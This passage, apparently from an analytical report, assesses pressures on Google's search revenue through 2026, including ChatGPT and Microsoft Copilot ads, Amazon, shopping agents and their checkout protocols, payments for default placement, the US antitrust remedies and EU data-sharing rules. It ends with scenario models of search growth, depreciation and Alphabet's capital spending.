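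ChatGPT's ads can't explain much of the third-quarter slowdown in Google's search revenue. If OpenAI earned about $0.25 billion from ads in that quarter, and all of it would otherwise have gone to Google, the loss would account for less than half a percentage point of the roughly five-point drop in growth. The actual loss must have been smaller, because OpenAI's sales staff told early advertisers to use budgets set aside for experiments. Southern (2026), in *ChatGPT Ads Vs. Google Search Ads*, notes that neither revenue figures nor surveys show how much money has left search.

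ChatGPT also earns far less ad revenue per query than Google. OpenAI says ChatGPT's search-like queries have reached a fifth of Google's volume, or about a trillion a year. The search-marketing firm seoClarity puts them at 7.5%, or about 375 billion. ChatGPT's ads are bringing in money at a rate of $2 billion a year, which is 0.2 cents per query on OpenAI's count and about 0.5 cents on seoClarity's. Google earned roughly 4 cents per search in 2025.

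The number of advertisers on ChatGPT has grown fast. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* (October 2026) said that more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns and that ads were available in 89 countries. That total includes every advertiser that has ever tried the platform. New Street Research, an investment research firm, estimated that ChatGPT had about 60,000 advertisers in early October, three times as many as at the end of August. By comparison, Google has half a million advertisers using AI Max alone.

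OpenAI reportedly expected $2.5 billion of ad revenue in 2026 and $11 billion in 2027, according to The Keyword (2026). It will almost certainly miss the first target. Its ads launched in February and were earning at an annual rate of only $1 billion at the end of August, so the 2026 total would be around $1 billion even if revenue held its Cyber Monday pace through December. OpenAI projects $102 billion for 2030, about 40% of Google's current search revenue. That is about $40 a year per free user, and the academic researchers estimate that OpenAI currently earns about $1 from each one and spends about $5 serving them.

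That gap gives OpenAI a strong reason to show more ads. Four of the seven advertising executives who spoke to Digiday said they were already seeing more ads, including after follow-up questions. Google has been adding ads to follow-up questions in AI Mode for the same reason, so users who switch from one product to the other to avoid ads may not see fewer of them.

### Other AI services

Microsoft has run ads in an AI assistant for longer than any other company. It says that ads in Copilot had a click-through rate 73% higher than ads on its search engine, Bing, between November 2024 and May 2025. This suggests that ads in a chat can attract clicks, although Microsoft sells the ads and chose the comparison. Copilot users may also ask different questions from Bing users.

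Some rivals have decided against ads. Perplexity, an AI search engine, began selling them in late 2024 but had given them up by early 2026, fearing that users would stop trusting its answers. Anthropic promised in February 2026 to keep Claude free of ads. Meta instead began using people's conversations with its AI assistant in December 2025 to choose the ads they see on Facebook and Instagram.

Google loses queries, but not advertisers, to Claude and Perplexity, so advertisers still have to reach those users elsewhere. Meta, by contrast, can earn money from shopping questions without putting an ad next to the answer. Someone who asks its assistant about hiking boots may later see an ad for boots on Instagram.

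### Amazon

Amazon has competed with Google for shoppers' searches for much longer than any chatbot. Many people who know they want a coffee machine start their search on Amazon, where brands pay to appear among the first results. Amazon's advertising business brought in about $56 billion in 2024 and $69 billion in 2025, a little under a third of Google's search revenue that year. These totals include ads on Amazon's video service and on other websites as well as search ads.

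Amazon can show a brand which ads led to a sale, since the shopper sees the ad and pays on the same site. But it has little to offer insurers, banks or airlines, and searches for their services are among Google's most valuable. Judge Mehta found that Google had a monopoly in search text ads, but did not find one in the wider search advertising market, which includes product ads on Amazon.

Amazon has also been one of Google's big customers. In July 2025 it stopped buying Google's Shopping ads, the product listings with pictures, and about a month later it resumed only outside the United States. Google's revenue from retailers still grew strongly that quarter, probably because other retailers bought the ad space Amazon left, perhaps at lower prices. Google's search revenue has grown alongside Amazon's advertising for a decade, so a large rival for shoppers' searches doesn't necessarily stop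 it growing. But most of that growth came while the online advertising market was expanding quickly, and ChatGPT competes for a much wider range of questions than Amazon does.

### When an AI agent does the buying

An AI agent can remove the search ad from a purchase. Suppose a runner tells an agent to buy size 9 running shoes for under $100. The agent checks prices and stock at several shops, picks a pair and sends the payment details to the seller. The runner never sees a results page and no ad auction takes place, so this query has zero paid clicks in the revenue equation.

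The company that runs the agent can charge the shop a commission instead. When OpenAI launched a checkout inside ChatGPT in September 2025, it reportedly charged shops that use the e-commerce platform Shopify 4% of each sale. A retailer that aims for $4 of sales per dollar of advertising spends $25 on ads for a $100 sale, so a $4 commission looks cheap by comparison.

Google would need many commissions to replace its ad revenue, but it could also collect them on purchases that don't come from ads. Suppose 100 purchases of $100 each begin on Google. If 16 come from ads and the retailer pays $25 for each, Google earns $400. A 4% commission on all 100 purchases would also earn $400, so Google would gain from switching to commissions only if fewer than 16 of the purchases came from ads. The real threshold is probably lower, because shops may refuse to pay commissions on sales they used to get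 through free links.

OpenAI's checkout in ChatGPT did not catch on. It started with American sellers on Etsy, and Shopify merchants were slow to join. Walmart offered about 200,000 products through it and found that people were only a third as likely to buy inside ChatGPT as when they clicked through to Walmart's own site. In March 2026 OpenAI scaled the feature back and let merchants handle payment themselves. Shoppers once again have to buy on the merchant's site or app, and OpenAI can charge for the click that takes them there.

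In January 2026, Google launched the Universal Commerce Protocol with Shopify, Etsy, Wayfair, Target and Walmart. The protocol is a free technical standard that lets any AI agent read a shop's catalogue and place an order. PPC Land reports that Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Salesforce and Stripe joined the council that guides its development in April. In May, Originality.ai, a firm that makes software for detecting AI-written text, scanned more than 3 million websites and found only 26 public implementations. By July, Google had named Target and Steve Madden, a shoe brand, as merchants already using the protocol. It had also announced Universal Cart, which lets people put items from several shops into one basket and pay for them together.

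Large retailers have reason to be wary of shopping agents, because a retailer that lets an agent choose loses the chance to suggest other products and may learn less about its customer. Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 to stop its shopping agent from buying on Amazon's site for users. If large retailers keep agents out, shoppers will have to keep visiting their sites themselves, which would help protect search ads.

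### What Google pays for default placement

Most people never change the search engine that comes with their phone or browser. Google pays Apple, Samsung, Mozilla and others to make its engine the default, and these payments are part of its traffic acquisition costs. The payments totaled $26.3 billion in 2021. Apple received about $20 billion in 2022. Under their agreement, Apple got 36% of the advertising revenue from searches in Safari and Google kept the rest.

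If the $20 billion was 36% of the revenue, those searches earned about $56 billion, roughly a third of Google's search revenue that year. Judge Mehta found that about half of American searches went through default placements Google had paid for. Another 20% came through copies of Chrome that users had installed themselves.

Google would keep some of that revenue if it lost the default, because some users would switch back. Its own analysts once estimated that it would lose 60% to 80% of searches on iPhones if Apple chose another engine. For every $100 of revenue lost in Safari, Google would save the $36 it now pays Apple, so its profit would fall by less than its revenue.

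Giving users a choice of search engine has a much smaller effect than changing the default. The economist Hunt Allcott and colleagues ran an experiment in which Google users had to pick a search engine, and Bing's share rose by only about one percentage point. When the researchers changed the default from Google to Bing, many people never changed it back. A partner that makes a rival the default is therefore a much bigger threat to Google than a screen that asks users which engine they prefer.

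Google's traffic acquisition costs rose 10% in the second quarter of 2026, while its advertising revenue rose 14%, so these costs fell from about 20.6% to 19.8% of advertising revenue. This doesn't show that default placement became cheaper, because the costs also cover Google's advertising network, which is shrinking.

### The US remedies

On September 2, 2025, Mehta set remedies for the monopolies he had found a year earlier. He refused the Justice Department's requests to make Google sell Chrome and to ban payments for default placement. He allowed the payments partly because Apple, Mozilla and phone makers depend on them, and partly because AI companies had become stronger competitors for placement than any earlier search engine. The remedies last six years, and a technical committee helps oversee them.

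| Decision | What could happen to queries | What could happen to costs |
|---|---|---|
| Google may not sign exclusive deals, and default contracts can last only one year | Partners can promote a rival search engine or chatbot too | Partners can ask for more money every year |
| Google must share some search data with qualified competitors | Rivals' results slowly improve, mainly for rare questions | Little change |
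| Google must sell search results and text ads to qualified competitors | New search engines can offer good results sooner | Fees from rivals offset part of the loss |
| Google keeps Chrome | No change | Google avoids paying a new owner for the default |

The limits on contracts also cover Chrome and the Gemini app. Google can't make its payments for Search depend on whether a phone maker also installs Gemini. A company such as Samsung could therefore accept money from Google for search and from OpenAI for a chatbot on the same phone. Google can still outbid everyone for the main search box, but it can no longer pay phone makers to keep competitors off their devices.

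Annual contracts give Apple more chances to bargain. If Apple's share of $56 billion in revenue rose from 36% to 40%, Google would pay about $2.2 billion more a year, but its reported search revenue wouldn't change. Few other companies could pay Apple $20 billion a year, which weakens its bargaining position. OpenAI, for example, expected only about $35 billion of revenue from all its products in 2026.

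A sale of Chrome would mainly have raised Google's costs. Suppose Chrome brings in 20% of Google's search revenue of around $250 billion a year, or $50 billion. If the new owner had demanded the same 36% share of revenue as Apple, Google would have paid it $18 billion a year. The new owner could also have made another search engine the default, which would have been far worse for Google.

The data-sharing order could matter most to chatbots. In April 2025, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, testified that Google had refused OpenAI's request for access to its search results. He wanted ChatGPT to answer 80% of queries with OpenAI's own search technology, but said this was years away. The order requires Google to give competitors parts of its index of web pages and some records of what people search for and click on, once they show that they can keep the data secure. It does not cover data about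 ads, so a rival that learns to answer "car insurance quote" as well as Google still has to sign up insurers as advertisers or buy text ads from Google.

If a rival shows Google's ads, Google shares the revenue with it. Google would normally report this revenue under "Google Network" instead of "Google Search & other", so search revenue could fall by more than Google's total advertising revenue.

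Google appealed in January 2026 and asked Mehta to suspend the requirements to share data and sell search results during the appeal, but not the limits on contracts. The Justice Department and a group of states also appealed in February. Higher courts could remove the remedies or make tougher ones possible, including the sale of Chrome. Until they decide, competitors have less reason to build products around Google's data.

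### Europe's demand for search data

The European Union's Digital Markets Act, a law for the largest online platforms, also obliges Google to share data on rankings, queries, clicks and views with rival search engines on fair terms, after anonymising personal data. The search engine DuckDuckGo complained in 2024 that Google's anonymisation removed about 99% of distinct queries. Common queries such as "weather" remain after such filtering, but a small search engine already has plenty of data about those and needs data about rare ones.

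In January 2026 the European Commission opened proceedings, planned to last six months, to specify what Google must share and on what terms. One question was whether makers of AI chatbots qualify to receive it. The law gives that right to search engines, and ChatGPT searches the web for some questions but answers many others without searching.

In September, Stacked Marketer's *ChatGPT Ads underdeliver, OpenAI's ad revenue doesn't, and Claude has a twin* (2026) reported that the EU had designated ChatGPT a search engine. That doesn't by itself give OpenAI a right to Google's data, because the EU also designates very large search engines under a separate law, the Digital Services Act, which requires them to assess and reduce risks to the public but doesn't give them a right to competitors' data.

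If chatbots qualify, ChatGPT could use the data to learn which pages people find useful for rare questions, and would depend less on other companies' search results. Google would lose queries only if users noticed the improvement and changed their habits, which could take years. The effect would stay mostly within Europe. Europe, the Middle East and Africa bring in a little under 30% of Alphabet's revenue. If rivals using the data took 5% of Google's search revenue across that whole region, Google's worldwide search revenue would fall by about 1.5%.

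Fines have cost Google more than data sharing so far. Rijo found three in Alphabet's filing for the third quarter of 2026. Google paid $5.2 billion in an Android case that began long before ChatGPT. The Commission had objected to how Google made phone makers install its search engine. Google also set aside $1.0 billion for two fines under the Digital Markets Act, which it appealed in October. These fines reduce profit but not search revenue. Google would lose revenue only if it had to change how it distributes Search or displays results, and users or advertisers then went elsewhere.

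## How long growth could last under different assumptions

Google's search revenue was about $250 billion in the four quarters to September 2026. Since October, people who follow the company have disagreed about whether search revenue growth will recover from 12%, stay there or keep slowing. Most of the disagreement is about AI Mode.

### Google's management

Google's executives expect AI to make people search more and so increase revenue as the company adds ads. On the *Q1 2026 earnings call* in April, Pichai (2026) said people loved AI Overviews and AI Mode and were "coming back to Search more". A month earlier, Ashkenazi told a Morgan Stanley conference that these features were increasing both commercial and total queries (Alphabet, 2026).

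Their strongest evidence comes from the year to June 2026, when AI Mode spread around the world with few ads and search revenue still grew by about 16% in each of the last three quarters, excluding currency effects. If the executives are right, most of the revenue from AI Mode is still to come. Schindler told analysts in October that AI Mode would earn more over time (Ehsan, 2026, *Google Admits Its AI Search Makes Less Money Than Regular Search*).

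By the end of 2027, Google should have been showing ads in AI Mode for at least a year in more than a dozen countries. If Schindler is still citing AI Mode as a drag on growth by then, the late arrival of ads will no longer be a good explanation.

### Analysts who expect a recovery

Most of the causes Google gave for the slowdown should be temporary. According to Ehsan, Schindler called exchange rates the "single largest driver" of it. He also said that some Asian retailers had cut advertising after the European Union ended a customs exemption for cheap parcels, and that media and entertainment companies were spending less after the World Cup. Ashkenazi added that the same quarter a year earlier had included about three percentage points of extra growth.

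Schindler's ranking also implies an upper limit on how much AI Mode reduced growth. If exchange rates were the largest cause and took off about 1.5 points, AI Mode took off less than 1.5 points, or under $0.85 billion in the quarter.

Eric Sheridan's team at Goldman Sachs still recommends buying Alphabet's shares. It cut its forecasts of earnings per share for 2027 and 2028 by only about 3% each, according to 张's article *看了财报后，高盛、摩根大通双双下调谷歌目标价* on a Chinese financial news site. The share price fell by four times that percentage in a day. But Goldman lists the disruption of search among the main risks to its view.

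In *Google Crashes, But It Won't Burn*, Battelle (2026) argues that Google has barely started to sell ads in AI Mode and has spent two decades learning how to sell ads. Battelle, who wrote an early book about Google, predicts that the company will add ad formats and countries over two quarters, and that its results for the first quarter of 2027 will make its shares rally.

A rally could have many causes, so search revenue would be a better test. Search revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 28% higher than two years earlier. If two-year growth drops well below 28% in the next few quarters without another currency swing, temporary causes can't be the whole explanation.

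### Those who expect revenue per query to keep falling

Silverio (2026), in *How Is AI Really Impacting Google?*, concludes that AI has expanded the search market but reduced Google's share of it, and that each search is now harder to earn money from. Silverio counts chatbots as part of this market, so Google's share can fall even while its own searches increase. Forrester likewise singled out one of Google's reasons for the slowdown as lasting.

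Their best argument is that AI Mode, unlike exchange rates, can hold back growth year after year as more shopping questions move to it. The third quarter of 2026 fits this view, since query growth sped up while revenue growth slowed.

Google could answer them by publishing its query growth. Without that number, the best evidence against them would be a quarter in which executives report slower query growth but revenue growth accelerates for reasons other than currency, because revenue per query would then have to be growing faster.

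Silverio and Google's management could both be right if people keep asking more questions.

### Two forecasts that missed

Analysts recently underestimated Google's search revenue, then overestimated it by almost the same amount. For the third quarter of 2025, they expected $54.99 billion, according to investingLive's *Alphabet posted better-than-expected Q3 earnings and revenue* (2025), and search revenue was $56.57 billion. A year later, they expected $64.85 billion and it was $63.35 billion.

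The 2025 forecast implied growth of about 11%, close to the previous quarter's 12%. Analysts had assumed that growth would continue at about the same rate, and they missed the acceleration. They were still too cautious a quarter later, in the fourth quarter, when Alphabet's total revenue grew by 18% against an expected 15.5% (Otto, 2026, *Alphabet and Amazon earnings review and outlook*).

For the third quarter of 2026, analysts expected growth of almost 15%, about what Google would have achieved if the comparison with a stronger quarter a year earlier had been the only drag on growth. They seem to have allowed for little besides that comparison, even though management had warned about exchange rates in July. Goldman's forecast of $64.2 billion was closer but still too high.

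Alphabet's total revenue was much easier to predict. *Alphabet postQ* (Kataria, 2026) reports that in July analysts expected $126.9 billion for the third quarter, less than 1% below the actual figure. But their forecasts by October were about $1.7 billion too low for Google Cloud, which rents computing power and AI models to other companies, and $1.5 billion too high for Search. Errors like these largely offset each other in the total, so a forecast for Alphabet can be accurate even when the one for Search is far off.

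### The next four quarters

Analysts now think search growth may slow further in the fourth quarter of 2026 and the first half of 2027, according to 中财网's *AI冲击谷歌搜索帝国 华尔街下调长期盈利预期* (2026). They expect the shares to recover from the second quarter of 2027, as year-over-year comparisons get easier and AI Mode earns more outside the United States. Alphabet's management expects exchange rates to hurt slightly more in the fourth quarter than in the third.

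A simple projection shows how much of this would happen even if nothing about Google's business changed. It holds growth over two years at 28% and divides out the growth of the year before:

| Quarter | Growth a year earlier | Growth if the two-year rate stays at 28% |
|---|---|---|
| Q4 2026 | 17% | about 10% |
| Q1 2027 | 19% | about 8% |
| Q2 2027 | 17% | about 10% |
| Q3 2027 | 12% | about 15% |

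A slowdown from 12% growth to 8% in early 2027 would not mean that Google's position had worsened, though it would look alarming. Growth of 15% the following autumn would not be much of a recovery either. The projection also suggests that analysts expect the year-over-year comparison to get easier a quarter too early, because the second quarter of 2027 will still be compared with one that grew by 17%.

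Battelle chose a difficult quarter for his prediction, because search revenue in the first quarter of 2027 would have to be a third higher than two years earlier just for growth to stay at 12%.

### A three-year model

A small model can show how the different views play out over a longer period. It starts with $250 billion of annual search revenue and with 7 AI Mode queries for every 100 ordinary searches, close to Similarweb's estimate for October 2026. The growth in cost per click matches what Alphabet reported for the third quarter. All the other inputs are assumptions:

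| Input | AI Mode catches up | AI Mode stays low | AI Mode stays low and shoppers leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly growth of ordinary searches before AI Mode replaces any, weighted by what they earn | 6% | 6% | 1% |
| AI Mode queries after one, two and three years | 14, 21, 28 | 14, 21, 28 | 14, 21, 28 |
| Share of new AI Mode queries that replace an ordinary search | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Earnings of an AI Mode query, where an ordinary search earns 1 | 0.3 at the start, then 0.5, 0.75, 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
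| Yearly growth in cost per click | 4% | 4% | 4% |

The 6% growth in ordinary searches is a little below the recent 8% growth in paid clicks, because some of those clicks came from putting ads on new kinds of queries, which can't continue indefinitely. In the last column, rivals take commercial searches worth 5% of ordinary search revenue every year, so growth falls to 1%. In the AI Mode figures, queries double in the first year, then grow by half in the second and by a third in the third.

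In the first year of the middle case, ordinary searches would grow from 100 to 106, but 7 additional AI Mode queries replace 2.8 of them, leaving 103.2. AI Mode now handles 14 queries, up from 7, and each earns 0.3 units. That adds 4.2 units and brings revenue to 107.4. A 4% rise in click prices increases the total to 111.7 units, compared with 102.1 at the start. Revenue therefore grows by 9.4%, to about $273 billion.

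Repeating these steps gives the following results:

| | Start | AI Mode catches up | AI Mode stays low | AI Mode stays low and shoppers leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary searches in year 3, weighted by what they earn | 100 | 110.2 | 110.2 | 94.5 |
| Units earned by AI Mode queries in year 3 | 2.1 | 28.0 | 8.4 | 8.4 |
| Total units in year 3 | 102.1 | 138.2 | 118.6 | 102.9 |
| Total after three price rises of 4% | 102.1 | 155.4 | 133.4 | 115.8 |
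| Revenue after one year | $250bn | $281bn | $273bn | $261bn |
| Revenue after two years | | $324bn | $299bn | $272bn |
| Revenue after three years | | $381bn | $327bn | $284bn |
| Average yearly growth | | 15% | 9% | 4% |

Search revenue keeps growing in every case, but when AI Mode stays low and shoppers leave, nearly all the growth comes from charging more per click. If advertisers refused to pay higher prices in that case, revenue would grow by only about 0.3% a year.

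The case in which AI Mode catches up is probably too generous, because it assumes that every follow-up question from a shopper earns as much as a full search. But if 40% of AI Mode's new queries replace ordinary searches, it stops costing Google money once each query earns just 0.4 times as much as an ordinary search. If earnings per query rose only to that level, revenue would reach about $334 billion in the third year, an average growth rate of 10% a year.

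### Which assumption matters most

The next table starts from the case in which AI Mode stays low and changes one input at a time:

| Input | Range tried | Revenue in year 3 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earnings of an AI Mode query in year 3 | 0.3 to 1.0 | $327bn to $381bn | $54bn |
| Yearly growth of ordinary searches | 1% to 6% | $284bn to $327bn | $43bn |
| Yearly growth in cost per click | 3% to 7% | $317bn to $356bn | $38bn |
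| Share of new AI Mode queries that replace a search | 60% to 20% | $314bn to $339bn | $25bn |
| AI Mode queries added each year | 14 to none | $319bn to $334bn | $14bn |

The result depends most on how much an AI Mode query earns relative to an ordinary search, mainly because the assumed range is so wide. Google has not disclosed this figure, whereas the range for cost per click covers what Alphabet has reported since 2025. Even a small change in the growth of ordinary searches matters, because it applies to nearly all of Google's search revenue. One extra percentage point of growth a year adds about $9 billion by the third year, as much as raising AI Mode's relative earnings from 0.3 to 0.42.

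Low earnings in AI Mode reduce revenue less on their own than the share price fall might suggest. If AI Mode stopped growing, revenue in the third year would be $334 billion instead of $327 billion, a difference of 2%. Growth falls from 12% to 9% in the middle case mainly because ordinary searches are assumed to grow by 6%. If they grew by 8%, total revenue would grow by about 11% a year, even if AI Mode still earned as little as it does at the start.

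The model treats its inputs as independent, but they aren't. If rivals took many shoppers, for example, the remaining clicks might cost more. Google could also make AI Mode more prominent only when AI Mode earns enough, which would link its growth to its earnings.

### What it would take for revenue to shrink

Slower growth and decline have different causes. AI Mode can slow growth by earning less than the searches it replaces, but in the middle case it lowers annual growth by less than one percentage point. If cost per click rises by 4% a year, rivals would have to take a little over 9% of Google's ordinary search revenue every year for total revenue to shrink.

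The studies of chatbot users give little reason to expect losses that large soon, though they end before ChatGPT had ads or most of its current users. If click prices stopped rising, revenue would fall with a loss of about 5.5% a year, rather than 9%.

Prices could rise by 4% a year for a long time. The insurer that pays $250 for a customer worth $400 could absorb those increases for about 12 years if the same share of clicks still led to sales.

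### Revenue can grow while profit falls

Google also has to pay for the computers that produce AI answers. It spreads the cost of each server over the years it expects to use it, and this yearly charge is called depreciation. Alphabet's depreciation rose from $15 billion in 2024 to about $21 billion in 2025. Goldman expects depreciation plus amortisation (a similar charge for assets such as patents) to reach $38.8 billion in 2026 and $75.0 billion in 2027.

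In the case where shoppers leave, search revenue grows by about $11 billion in the first year. After paying a fifth of that to partners such as Apple, Google keeps about $8.6 billion. Alphabet does not report how much of its depreciation belongs to Search, but if we assume a quarter of the $36 billion increase does, Search's costs would rise by another $9 billion. Profit from Search would then fall slightly even though revenue grew by 4%. In the middle case, profit would still rise by almost $10 billion after the same costs.

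Analysts expect Alphabet's earnings per share to fall from about $19.76 in 2026, according to Goldman's forecast, to $14.84 in 2027, according to 中财网. This doesn't mean they expect search revenue to fall, because earnings in 2026 included large gains on Alphabet's shareholdings in other companies. In the second quarter, it reported earnings of $9.11 a share, while its operating income was just over $3 a share before tax. Depreciation will also be much higher in 2027.

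### Capital spending and free cash flow

Alphabet's capital spending, mostly on servers and data centres, was $51.36 billion in the third quarter of 2026, more than twice the $23.95 billion of a year earlier. Its free cash flow (cash from operations minus capital spending) was −$9.07 billion, while analysts had expected about −$3.5 billion.

Alphabet's free cash flow was negative because it spent more that quarter on equipment it expects to use for years than the roughly $42 billion of cash its operations brought in. The business was still profitable, and Xinhua reported that operating income rose by 30% to $40.6 billion.

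Forecasts of Alphabet's capital spending have been much further off than forecasts of its search revenue. In early February 2026, analysts expected the company to spend about $120.8 billion that year, according to S&P Global (2026). That month, Alphabet said it planned to spend $175 billion to $185 billion, and by July it had raised the plan to $195 billion to $205 billion. Its plan for 2025 had also been too low, at about $75 billion against actual spending of $91 billion. Goldman now expects Alphabet to spend about $350 billion in 2027 and to have free cash flow of −$40.6 billion that year, compared with $73.3 billion in 2025.

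Much of this spending is for Google Cloud's customers. Ashkenazi said in March that Cloud would get about half, or slightly more, of the computing power Alphabet used for machine learning in 2026. Customers wanted more than Google could supply, so it has also been renting capacity from other companies. By October, customers had signed contracts for $561 billion of future Cloud revenue. Management expects about 55% of it, or $309 billion, within two years.

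Search, YouTube, the Gemini app, model development and smaller businesses such as the driverless-car company Waymo share the rest. Search may need only a modest part of it. The rough estimate of $750 million a year for producing AI Mode's answers is less than half a percent of Alphabet's planned capital spending for 2026, though the true cost could be several times higher. Ashkenazi also said that Google can move capacity to where it is needed. If AI Mode needed fewer chips than planned, Google could rent them to Cloud customers as long as demand lasted.

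Search still helps to pay for the equipment that Cloud uses. Cloud made an operating profit of $11.1 billion in the third quarter, up from $3.6 billion a year earlier. If half of the capital spending was for Cloud, its share was about $26 billion. Cloud brings in more cash than its profit, because depreciation is not a cash payment, but probably not enough to cover that share.

According to 财联社's *海外研选* (2026), UBS expects Google to sell about $77 billion of its own AI chips directly to customers in 2027, but warns that selling hardware and renting expensive capacity could reduce Cloud's profit margins.

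Alphabet has promised to buy $924.4 billion of chips, servers, electricity and other things over the coming years, according to Rijo's reading of the company's latest filing. That is well above the $561 billion that Cloud customers have promised to pay, although the two sums cover different periods. If Cloud customers bought less than expected, Alphabet would have to cover more of these bills with advertising profits or borrowing.

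By December 2026, the annual cost of insuring Alphabet's debt against default for five years had reached a record of about 0.95% of the amount insured. That cost reflects Alphabet's spending and borrowing as well as the outlook for Search, so it can rise even while search revenue grows.
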